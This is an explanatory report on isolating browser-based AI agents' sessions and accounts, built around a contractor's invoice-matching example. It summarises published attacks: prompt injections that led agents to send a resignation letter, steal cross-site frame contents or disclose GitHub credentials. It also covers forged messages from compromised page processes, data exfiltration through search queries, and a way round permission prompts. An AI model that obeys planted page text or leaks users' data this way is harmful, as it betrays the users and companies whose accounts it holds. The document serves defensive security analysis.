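# Isolating the browser sessions and tools of AI agents on unmanaged devices and with sensitive data

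## What a browser agent can reach and what isolation changes

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Some agents are built into a browser, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity's Comet. Others are extensions, or separate programs that control an ordinary browser. An agent can do much of what its user could do, which is a security problem because anyone who can place text on a page the agent reads may be able to steer it. Isolation means limiting what a steered agent can reach, for example by giving it a separate browser session, restricting it to a short list of permitted sites or running its browser on another machine.

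In a hypothetical example, a contractor working on a personal laptop asks an agent to match supplier invoices in webmail to entries in a client company's finance application. The browser is signed in to 12 sites, including the webmail, the finance application and the contractor's own bank. The agent must also read a supplier's portal, which needs no sign-in. The laptop is an unmanaged device, meaning that the client company neither configures nor monitors it.

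### How the agent comes to act as the user

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, describe the agent as working in a loop of observing and acting. At each step, the agent observes the current state of the page, and the model chooses the next action based on everything in its context: the developer's and the user's instructions and all earlier observations and actions. The loop repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs the user.

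The model receives the page as a screenshot, text, or both. The text is often an accessibility snapshot, an outline of the page built on the same information that screen readers use. Each control in the outline has a reference, so a submit button might appear as "Submit" with the label e12. The model responds with a command to click e12. The harness, the program code around the model, performs the click and returns a new snapshot. In the contractor's task, an invoice email, a page of the finance application and the supplier's portal therefore enter the same context one after another.

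None of this requires the agent to know a password. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* explains that HTTP, the protocol between browser and site, does not link one request to the next, so a server sends the browser a small piece of data called a cookie, which the browser returns with later requests. CS 161's *Cookies and Session Management*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, says that after a successful login the server generates a session token and sends it as a cookie, which keeps the user logged in. The browser attaches the same cookie whether a person or an agent clicks, so the cookie can't be used to tell them apart.

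Companies usually control what software can do in their systems by granting it access through an API, an interface for programs with its own keys and permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents that operate the visible page instead in effect impersonate the human user and bypass those controls. Even if the finance application offers a read-only key for programs, an agent in the contractor's session has the same rights as the contractor.

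What else the agent gets depends on where its browser runs. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, distinguish three arrangements:

- An extension in the user's everyday browser has direct access to open tabs and active sessions and, depending on its permissions, to local files.
- A clean browser that the agent launches on the same computer starts without the user's cookies or saved passwords, but it can still get at the file system.
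- A remote browser in a sandbox starts with neither, although some products let the user sign in during the task and keep that information for later sessions.

An agent's reach is everything it could read, change or send data to if an attacker controlled its decisions. The contractor's agent, running as an extension, can reach all 12 signed-in sites, although its task needs only two of them and the portal.

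### The boundaries that browsers already enforce

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) traces browsers' security against hostile pages to two mechanisms, the sandbox and the same-origin policy. A sandbox is an environment that restricts the files, processes and network connections available to a program. The browser's sandbox keeps code from a web page away from the user's device. The same-origin policy separates sites inside the browser, so an attacker's page cannot read or alter a bank's page that is open at the same time.

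An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site count as two origins because their schemes and ports differ. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* says the same-origin rule is meant to let people visit sites they do not trust without those sites interfering in their sessions with honest ones.

The same-origin policy restricts code, but users can still copy a figure from one site and paste it into another. Zverev and colleagues point out that many useful agent tasks consist of such copying. An agent has the same freedom as the user, so a page that cannot read a bank's site can still try to persuade the agent to read it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 and carried out a full cross-origin theft on one of them. They conclude that in such cases the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to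 manipulation.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes two more losses. First, browsers ask a person before a site may use the camera, and they show the site's origin in the address bar. Both protections rely on somebody looking, and perhaps nobody is when an agent controls the browser. Second, when the harness turns a page into text, it hides who wrote each part. An outside advertisement and the site's own checkout button reach the model in the same form, and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

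In the running example, a rough count gives 156 possible cross-site flows that the same-origin policy no longer controls. The twelve signed-in sites and the portal make 13 origins, if each site counts as one, and the agent can carry data from any of them to any of the other 12 (13 × 12 = 156). Each direction counts separately because moving an invoice number from webmail into the finance application is part of the agent's task, while moving a supplier's bank details from the finance application to the portal may be a leak. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) makes the same distinction in its tests, which pair a source page with a sink page. Each site that an attacker runs adds 13 more outward flows, one from each origin.

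The count leaves out flows that begin and end on one site, and some of those are serious. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an agent that posts confidential account details in a public comment on the same site. Forwarding a private email from the contractor's webmail to a stranger is another such flow. The data never crosses between origins in the browser, so even a perfect same-origin policy for agents would allow it.

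### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that the model obeys as if it were the user's instruction. Older web defences miss it because it needs no program code. In cross-site scripting, an attacker inserts executable markup into a page, and sites defend against this by sanitising what users submit. A plain sentence contains no markup, so, as Iqbal observes, it passes sanitisation and takes effect when an agent reads it.

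Zverev and colleagues list three ways an attacker can get in, and each has a parallel in the contractor example. The attacker may run a whole website, which could be the supplier portal. The attacker may post text on a legitimate site as one of its users, and emailing an invoice has much the same effect. Or the attacker may control a frame embedded in a legitimate page, typically an advertisement.

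OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack from the company's own testing. An automated attacker places a malicious email in a user's inbox, and the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working, the agent finds the email, treats its contents as instructions and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the exploit to train a more resistant model, but the example still matters because the user asked for nothing risky and the agent needed no access beyond what the request plausibly required.

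### Why isolation assumes that some attacks succeed

Developers can make capture less likely by training the model to ignore planted instructions and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Or they can accept that capture will sometimes happen and restrict what a captured agent can do.

The case for taking the second course seriously rests on an argument about how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives a clear version of it, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which tell the database engine in advance what is data, so that it never treats the field's contents as a command. A language model has no such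 separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and instructions and data are both text. Developers can train a model to prefer its instructions, or mark the data as data, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish between the two. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

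The NCSC essay therefore treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. If a model can always be tricked this way, designers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, and limit that with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. David C suggests that where the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may not suit a language model. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to be optimistic, wrote in the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

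Results from 2026 give some reason to doubt this view. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attack attempts in each. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the earlier Opus 4.8 and in 3.7% against Opus 5. With a mode that screens incoming content and blocks dangerous outgoing actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws roughly the conclusion stated in its title.

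That reading seems premature. Anthropic ran the test itself, on its own product. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 2.3% per scenario. An attacker who can keep trying may also succeed despite a low success rate per attempt. In Anthropic's coding test, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded, but with 200 attempts allowed per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic fairly notes that its test attackers get chances to practise that real ones usually lack. Resistance also varies a good deal between models, and a company that lets contractors bring their own agents does not choose the model. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts.

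The expected damage from an attack is roughly the chance that it captures the agent multiplied by the damage a captured agent can do. Training and filters reduce that chance, while isolation reduces the damage. When ordinary program code enforces the isolation, cleverer wording doesn't help an attacker get past it. For example, if the agent's browser holds no session at the contractor's bank, no email can make the agent send money from there unless someone supplies the login.

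Researchers who design such limits often test them by assuming the worst about the first factor. Zverev and colleagues let the attacker choose the model's output whenever untrusted content has entered its input, while the harness still checks every action. Iqbal assumes that the attacker can persuade the model to follow any instruction it reads. Neither claims that real models are this weak. Under these assumptions, any protection that remains comes from the limits rather than from the model's good behaviour, which may change with the next release.

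Limiting what an agent can reach does not make it safe, because it can still misuse whatever the task needs. A forged invoice could lead the contractor's agent to record a false match in the finance application even if every other site were closed to it. David C cites a strict remedy from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is to reduce a model's privileges to those of a party while the model processes that party's information. An agent reading a supplier's email would then have only the supplier's rights, which do not include editing the company's accounts. Applied literally, the rule would stop the attack but also prevent much of the agent's work. Any limit on reach also depends on the code that enforces it, and both research designs assume an uncompromised browser and harness.

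### Three aims under one word

People use "isolation" for at least three different aims, and much confusion about products comes from treating them as one.

The oldest purpose of browser isolation is to protect the device from web pages. A page's code could break out of the browser and install something on the laptop, and the browser sandbox exists to prevent this. Remote browser isolation goes further by running the browser, along with any hostile code, on another machine and sending the user only a picture or a cleaned copy of the page.

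A company whose contractors use unmanaged laptops needs to protect its data from those devices. It does not know whether a laptop has malware, who else uses it, or what happens to downloaded invoices when the contract ends. The company can keep the data off the laptop, for instance by showing the finance application through a remote browser that blocks downloads and copying.

The newest aim is to protect the user's accounts from a misled agent. Such an agent can do damage even if the page's code stays in its sandbox and the laptop is uncompromised, because it acts in sessions that the user opened, where the browser accepts its clicks as legitimate. The useful limits are on which sessions the agent can use, which sites it can act on, and what data it can send and where. Requiring a person's approval before certain actions can also help.

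A measure can serve one of these aims and do nothing for the others. The sandbox does not stop an agent from forwarding an email, because no code escapes when it does so. If the company issued the contractor a managed laptop, it would know far more about malware on the device but no more about what the agent would do after reading an invoice containing malicious instructions. The clean local browser that Shapira and colleagues describe starts without the contractor's 12 sessions but leaves the files on the disk exposed. Zverev and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the browser itself, assuming that other defences handle them, so a company that adopted their design would still have to keep its browsers patched.

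Remote browsers are the easiest to misjudge because they can serve the first two aims very well. If the company moves the contractor's whole browser to a server, signs it in to the same 12 sites and lets the agent work there, hostile code no longer runs on the laptop and the invoices are no longer saved to its disk. However, the agent can still carry data along all 156 flows.

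## What happens when an agent shares the user's browser

An attacker who takes over the contractor's agent can use only those of the 156 flows that the product allows, and products differ considerably. Some harnesses show the model a single page. Others also show it every open tab, or whatever the user has typed into a form, and some let the model type and click. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded these differences in late January and early February 2026 by testing Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension. They list Atlas twice because its Agent Mode, in which the agent operated pages itself, behaved very differently from its ordinary chat.

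### What seven products let their agents read

The two researchers asked what an agent reads on a page, whether it enters text there, and whether it carries earlier chats into other tabs. They built small test pages on two domains, each with a sentence about an animal that a fictional Alice likes. For example, they wrote that Alice likes cats on one page and that she likes horses in a frame inside it (a separate web page embedded in the first, as advertisements often are). An agent that answers "cats and horses" has read the frame. They recorded a "yes" after one success and repeated failed attempts at least three times in fresh chats.

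| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads hidden page elements | Reads password fields | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | No | Yes, in Auto Browse |
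| Comet | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | After permission to switch modes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |

Every product read pages as the signed-in user sees them, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only in its logged-in setting. An attacker can put instructions in page elements hidden from the user. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that appeared on screen only as dots.

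None of the products consistently applied anything like the same-origin policy. Copilot read every open tab without requesting permission but did not appear to detect frames within pages. Comet read frames from any site, but read other tabs only if they came from the same site as the page in view. The four configurations that ignored frames from other sites also ignored frames from the page's own site, even though the same-origin policy would have allowed access to those.

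A "no" in the table can mean either that the agent never received the frame's content or that it had the content but didn't use it. In Firefox, the agent receives a page's text only when the user clicks "Summarize page", which produces a visible prompt containing that text without the page's frames. Atlas's ordinary chat may have had the frame content and left it out, since its summaries sometimes included that content in early experiments but not in the official ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say that their tests cannot always identify the cause, so they report what agents *do* rather than what they *can* do. The cause makes a large difference to isolation, because a prompt injection might get a model to reveal content it would otherwise leave out, but can't supply text that the harness withheld.

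### The theft that worked, and the products that met its preconditions

All four agents that read frames from other sites could also type into pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this combination to steal data through Atlas in Agent Mode. When a user asked for a summary of a page, text planted on the page led the agent to include the contents of a frame from another site and submit the result to the attacker. The harness did not prevent the agent from entering text from one origin into a form belonging to another.

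The frame could also steal content from the page around it, which is probably more serious than the reverse. An attacker who embeds a bank's page usually gets little, because sites that hold private data often forbid other sites from framing them, and browsers may withhold the user's cookies from frames. But many legitimate pages show advertisements in frames. If the contractor's webmail did, a single advertisement could in principle steal the emails in the inbox.

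Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not carry it out on them. These agents refused a plain instruction on a test page. The researchers did not try to develop a more sophisticated attack, and they warn that the refusals are not evidence that one would fail. Claude for Chrome particularly concerned them because it was the only one that could run its own code inside a page. In their demonstration, an instruction in a frame led it to alter the surrounding page, which came from another site, but only after the user had confirmed the action.

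They also describe an attack that requires no prompt injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes answered questions with information from pages the user had visited earlier. If one of those pages was a fake bank site, the agent could give out its telephone number weeks later when the user asked for their bank's number. The agent's memory does not reliably separate facts by the site they came from. The researchers showed this mixing with their animal pages, not with a real fraud.

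The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied when the paper came out. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack.

OpenAI was right that the researchers used a simplified injection and did not measure its success rate. Those limits affect what the test shows about how easily an attacker can take over the agent, but the finding is about what the attacker can do with the agent afterward.

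### How reading and sending combine into a leak

Copilot could read every tab, which sounds like the worst result in the table. Yet in their advice to users, Roesner and Kohlbrenner place Edge with Brave and Firefox among the products with stronger security properties. Copilot could not type into a page, so an attacker who captured it would have had one fewer way to get the data out. (The tests did not look at every other way, such as requesting a web address with data in it.)

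Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security firm published in January 2026, offers a general way to think about such combinations. It divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the model. Browsing origins are the sites that hold the user's private data, each a zone of its own. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's pages. Trail of Bits then names four kinds of violation, each a movement of data between zones:

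- **Injection** brings untrusted text from the external network into the chat context.
- **Context in** brings private data from a site into the chat context, and from there to the model provider's servers if another company runs the model.
- **Reverse context in** uses the chat context to change something on the user's side, for example by logging in to a site or adding to the browsing history.
- **Context out** puts data from the chat context into a request that an outsider can observe.

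An attacker can mislead the user with injection alone. For example, Trail of Bits got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. With injection and context out, the attacker obtains the conversation. With context in as well, the attacker obtains data from any site where the user is signed in, because the browser attaches the user's cookies to the agent's requests. Trail of Bits combined all three on real products. In a variation, the agent searched the web for nearby restaurants, and the personalised results revealed the user's location.

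A less familiar attack brings the attacker's session into the user's browser. In one case, a malicious page got the agent to log the user in to an account that the attacker controlled. None of the user's data leaves the browser at that moment, but if the user mistakes the account for their own, the attacker can see whatever they later enter there.

The testers also produced a leak within a single site by sending a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the account's owner asked the agent for a summary, it collected contact names or snippets of other messages and passed them on. If the agent had a tool for operating the page, it could also reply through Instagram itself. Nothing separated what a stranger wrote from what the account's owner could see.

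Context out is hard to prevent. Some of the products allowed requests only to approved domains, but Trail of Bits still got data out through search queries and the address lookups that a computer makes before connecting to a site. Any request that the agent can trigger and an outsider can observe may carry data out.

The contractor's task involves all four movements even without an attacker. The agent reads a supplier's email, reads the finance application, records a match there and sends requests to the supplier's portal. The company therefore can't fix the problem by removing a single dangerous tool.

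Trail of Bits proposes to extend the same-origin policy to the chat. The harness would list every origin whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere while the list was empty, only to the listed origin once there was one, and nowhere once there were several. This would stop the cross-site leaks, but it would also block the contractor's work, because an agent that had read the webmail could not then open the finance application. The rule suits tasks that stay on one site, though it would not prevent the Instagram case if the agent could reply on the same site.

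The firm does not name the products because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, and it gives no success rates. Its results show that these combinations worked on several real browsers, but not which browsers a company should avoid.

Data can also reach the vendor without an attacker. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports a proposed class action in which two users allege that Perplexity collected the addresses of sites they visited after they had turned that collection off. No court has ruled on the claim.

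### When an attacker controls the process that displays a page

Besides planted text, a page may contain code that exploits a bug in the browser. Trail of Bits notes that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches.

Modern browsers limit the damage from such bugs through site isolation, which gives each site its own process. An attacker who takes over one page's process normally cannot read the user's bank page in another process without a further bug that breaks out of the sandbox, and sandbox escapes are hard to find.

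*Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this protection still works when an agent is added to the browser. The study covered two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions. All nine run the agent in a trusted part of the browser, separate from the processes that display web pages, and the two sides exchange messages. The user types requests into a panel, which also sends them to the agent as messages.

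The agents did not check who had sent a request. An attacker in control of a page's process could send a message in the same form as one from the panel, and the agent would carry it out as if the user had asked. This worked on eight of the nine products. The ninth, WebPilot, only reads and summarises pages, so it had no dangerous actions to exploit. The forged request looks genuine to the model, so its training against prompt injection helps little. The researchers' ordinary prompt injections failed whenever they required several actions in a row, whereas forged requests completed long sequences. In one test an agent fetched the abstract of a paper from a signed-in conference submission site, and in another it sent a phishing email from the user's Gmail account.

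A compromised page could also read stored user data. In seven of the nine products, it could read the user's key for the model provider's service, and in the other two, the user's name and email address. The HARPA AI extension kept its secrets in storage protected by the same-origin policy, but it returned the contents when a page process requested them.

These attacks depend on a browser bug, so the researchers used an old version of Chromium with known flaws. Against a fully patched browser, an attacker would need a new bug, which is expensive but plausible. The researchers counted, on average, at least one Chrome flaw every two months from 2023 to 2025 that allowed an attacker to run code inside a page's process.

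Even then, process separation provides some protection. The browser labels each message with the origin of the process that sent it, and a compromised page cannot forge the label. The developers of these agents could have checked this label but had not. Lee and colleagues recommend accepting requests only from the agent's own panel and blocking page processes from the agent's storage, neither of which requires a redesign. These protections depend on the trusted side remaining uncompromised.

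BrowserOS addressed the issues the researchers reported, and the other vendors had not yet responded. However, BrowserOS also moved to a design that routes requests through a small server on the user's computer, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker's web page could send forged requests to this server without exploiting a browser bug.

Checking the sender does not stop planted text, which arrives through a channel the agent is supposed to read. To counter it, Lee and colleagues kept page content away from the agent's planner and had a second model compare each proposed action with the plan. In 100 tests per product, attack success fell from 89% to zero on BrowserOS and from 52% to zero on Nanobrowser, one of the extensions. On BrowserOS, withholding page content from the planner stopped 85 of the 100 attempts before the second model had to intervene.

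The zeros deserve caution because each attack asked for a single action, opening a web address, and the researchers had adapted their attacks to the products' original defences rather than to the new one. They call the new defence's effect on ordinary tasks marginal, but BrowserOS completed 14 of 100 with it and 20 without it. That is a drop of nearly a third, though with so few tasks it could be chance.

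Anthropic's Chrome extension, which Lee and colleagues did not test, seems to have had a similar flaw in that it did not check who was speaking for the user. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, a newsletter article, the security company LayerX disclosed in May 2026 that the extension accepted instructions from any script running under the claude.ai origin, including one inserted by another extension. An extension that had requested no permissions could get Claude to share a private file from Google Drive.

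### LayerX's test of six products

In June 2026 LayerX published a second disclosure, which received wider attention. It described an attack called BioShocking that worked on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. LayerX has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells an "AI & Browser Security Platform", which its website advertises beside Noa's *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (2026).

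In the test, a user asked the agent to play a game on a web page. The game led the agent to conclude that normal rules did not apply. Its final stage used the user's signed-in account at GitHub, a site for storing code, where LayerX had put a file of test credentials. All six agents disclosed the credentials. No boundary separated the game's page from the GitHub session, so the only obstacle was the model's judgment about what to refuse, which the game had altered.

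LayerX does not report how many attempts it made or which versions it used, so "six out of six" means only that the attack worked at least once on each product. The setting also favoured the attacker, since a user who asks an agent to win a game has given the page some authority to set the rules. An agent matching invoices would have less reason to follow the page's rules.

The results are also older than they look. LayerX submitted its report on Comet on 20 October 2025, those on the other four browsers ten days later, and the one on Anthropic's extension on 26 January 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their experiments in roughly the same weeks as that last submission, and Anthropic's extension refused a plain instruction from a page. Apparently the same product could refuse a crude instruction and follow a more elaborate one, as the two researchers had warned.

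According to LayerX, OpenAI's product is fixed, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity's case is "closed / ignored", and the other three vendors did not respond. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) reported on 30 June that most vendors had not fixed the problem. It would not matter much to a user whose agent had no access to a signed-in GitHub account.

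### What has changed since the tests

Atlas, the only product on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed their theft, is no longer supported. OpenAI scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026 and tells administrators in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* to move former Atlas users to another browser. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports the explanation from OpenAI's James Sun that getting people to change browsers had proved harder than adding features to the ones they already used.

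OpenAI's replacements for Atlas include a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, a cloud browser for agents and a Chrome extension. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI recommends the extension for tasks that need the user's existing Chrome profile, signed-in session or open tabs, so an agent can still share the user's session. With the extension, an agent would again have access to all 12 of the contractor's accounts. But the replacements are different software, and the Atlas results do not show whether the same theft would work on them.

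Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) describes two attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser found by the security company Zenity Labs. In one, content such as a calendar invitation led the agent to read files on the user's computer and send them to the attacker while still giving the user the expected answer. The browser's sandbox did not prevent this because the agent itself had access to the disk. The other attack abused the agent's access to a password manager and could let the attacker take over the user's account. Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before Zenity published in March 2026.

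In May, Anthropic added permission prompts to its extension for sensitive actions. AI Central reports that LayerX got around them within three hours by forcing the extension into a mode in which it acts without asking. The models behind the extension have also changed, and Anthropic's much lower attack rates for Opus 5 date from July, after all of these tests.

When Roesner and Kohlbrenner began testing Chrome, Gemini could not enter text on a page. Google added that ability with Auto Browse in late January, while they were still testing, which put Chrome in the group that met the preconditions for theft. Google's published design limits the agent to origins related to the task, but the researchers found it unclear how Chrome determines which origins are related. A company that had approved Chrome for its contractors in mid-January because the agent could only read would have needed to reconsider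 within weeks.

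## Giving the agent its own session and accounts

Whoever sets up the agent's browser chooses which accounts it is signed in to, even though the vendor decides when the agent may type into pages. The options range from a browser with no logins to the one the contractor uses all day. The table lists them from strictest to loosest, with what each would hold during the invoice task.

| Arrangement | Cookies | Saved passwords | Browsing history | What a captured agent could still do |
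|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | None from earlier sessions | None | None | Read public pages and send out whatever the user put in the request |
| Temporary session | Only from logins during the task | None | This task only | Act on those sites until the session ends |
| Separate profile | From sites the user signed in to in that profile | Only those saved there | That profile's | Act on webmail and the finance application in this task and later ones |
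| Dedicated account with narrow rights | The agent's own login | Only the agent's | Depends on the browser | Whatever the account's role permits, such as recording a false match |
| The user's own profile | All 12 sites | All, though some products hide them from the model | All | Act on all 12 sites as the contractor |

The table has no column for agent memory because that memory usually belongs to the user's account with the AI company, not to the browser, so the agent can have the same memory in all five arrangements.

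### From no logins to the user's own profile

Atlas had a logged-out mode in which the agent would not use any existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. The mode disappeared with Atlas in August. Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents, has something similar, since it sometimes uses a remote browser instead of the user's own Chrome. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, this is a new browser instance, and when a site requires a login, the task stops until the user takes over.

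An agent without logins may still hold private data. Google says Spark draws on connected apps, earlier chats and the user's location, among other sources. If the contractor pastes a list of unpaid invoices into the request, a hijacked agent can type that list into a form on an attacker's site. Without logins, the agent can't open the contractor's mail or the finance application, which limits what an attacker can reach but also prevents the agent from doing the job.

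A temporary session allows logins but deletes them afterwards. When Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, needs to click or fill in a form, Microsoft starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) for that one conversation, with no network connection to the user's device or the company's intranet. Researcher asks the user before it signs in anywhere, and Microsoft discards the session at the end. A captured agent could still misuse the finance application during the task, and any emails it sent or records it changed would remain. But if a malicious invoice arrived the next day, the agent reading it would start with no logins.

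A browser profile is a separate set of cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions within the same browser. It keeps its logins from one task to the next. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking, healthcare and government. Microsoft's support page for Copilot in Edge explains that Copilot is signed in to any site where the user is already signed in, so Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies first or starting with a new profile.

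OpenAI builds this separation into two of its products. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own state and does not use the Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The cloud browser runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it has its own cookies and sessions and does not use the open tabs, history, saved passwords or logins of the user's personal browser.

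The vendors give different advice on the contractor's task. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records among the tasks people can give the cloud browser. Anthropic strongly advises against using its Chrome extension to manage financial accounts or to open work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Using a separate profile would still go against that advice, because the agent would have to open the finance application, which is the sensitive account.

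A separate browser profile leaves the files on the laptop's disk exposed, just as a clean browser does, because the agent's profile and the user's normally run under the same operating-system account.

A separate profile limits which sites the agent can use, but it takes a dedicated account to limit what the agent can do within a site. The client company could create an account in the finance application that can view invoices and record matches but can't change a supplier's bank details or approve a payment. That would restore some of the control companies have over programs that use an API. A captured agent could still record a false match, but the logs would show which account did it, and the company could close that account without locking out the contractor. No browser vendor can supply such an account, because the finance application controls what each user can do. The account also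 works poorly without a separate profile, because if the contractor signs in to it in an everyday browser, the agent can still reach the other 11 sessions.

Microsoft applies the same idea to the computer itself. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced a preview in which agents receive a separate standard Windows account. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) extended this with sessions that keep an agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Windows records everything the agent does under the agent's own identity, so an administrator can tell its actions from the user's. This was an early preview, and the first release was to support only non-interactive sessions.

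Companies can require this isolation through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, but the client company can't do so here because it doesn't manage the contractor's laptop. If the agent signs in to the finance application with the contractor's username and password, it also has the contractor's full rights there, regardless of which Windows account it runs under.

In Google's business version of Chrome, the agent instead works under the employee's identity. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, presents it as a safeguard that the agent cannot access or export data that the employee is not allowed to. This stops the agent from gaining rights beyond the employee's, but a hijacked agent still has all the rights the employee has.

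Running an agent in the user's own browser profile isolates it the least, and several current products depend on this arrangement. Claude in Chrome works with the user's existing logins, and Gemini's auto browse has access to every site the user is signed in to. When the user installs OpenAI's extension, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Chrome may ask for permission to read and change data on all websites and to read browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices. OpenAI's software sets narrower limits within that access. Codex, the agent that uses the extension, asks the user by default before using each new website, and it asks every time before consulting the history.

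Anthropic defends running its agent in the user's profile on the grounds that the agent now resists most attacks. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with all safeguards on, 0.3% of the attacks in Anthropic's own test succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that the company judged to be of low severity. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes bugs, which vendors fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which patches don't remove. Even at a 0.3% success rate, each successful attack puts all 12 of the contractor's accounts at risk.

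### What a separate profile changes for the contractor

Suppose the contractor creates a profile that is signed in only to webmail and the finance application. Including the supplier's portal, that leaves three origins and reduces the flows among them from 156 to 3 × 2 = 6. The agent can no longer reach the bank or nine other sites.

The agent can still send data to the open web. Each attacker-run site now adds three outward flows instead of 13, but a single flow is enough to leak the client company's accounts. The agent could also email the same data. The profile therefore protects the contractor's other accounts well but hardly protects the client company's data, because the agent has to read that data to do its task.

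Webmail is riskier to share than most logins because many sites let users reset their password through an emailed link. A captured agent could request a link for one of the ten sites that the contractor left out, open the email and choose a new password. Banks usually ask for further proof of identity, but many other sites don't. A separate mailbox that receives only supplier invoices would prevent such resets and keep the rest of the contractor's correspondence away from the agent.

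### Logins that spread or outlast the task

The count of three origins is correct only if each login opens one site. With single sign-on, a user logs in once with a central service and can then open many applications. The service keeps its own cookie in the browser. When the user opens another application, that application redirects the browser to the service, which recognises the cookie and sends the browser back with proof of identity. This requires no password, so a captured agent can open a new application by visiting its address.

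If the client company's single sign-on covers the finance application and nine others, the contractor's new profile can reach all ten. Adding webmail, the portal and the sign-on service makes 13 origins, which brings the number of flows back to 156. The company can prevent this by giving the agent a dedicated account that is assigned only to the finance application.

Cookies can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a site marks a cookie as valid for its whole domain, the browser sends it to every subdomain. When a company's finance and payroll applications run on two subdomains and share a login cookie, signing in to one also gives access to the other, even though the same-origin policy treats them as separate origins.

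Logins may also last longer than the task that needed them. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added sign-in to the cloud browser on 25 August 2026, though its documentation had said until shortly before then that the browser would not sign in anywhere. A login now carries over to later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Notebookcheck points out that the cookie gives access to the account without the password or second factor. If the contractor matches invoices on Friday and asks for restaurant suggestions on Monday, the agent that reads the restaurant pages may still be signed in to the finance application.

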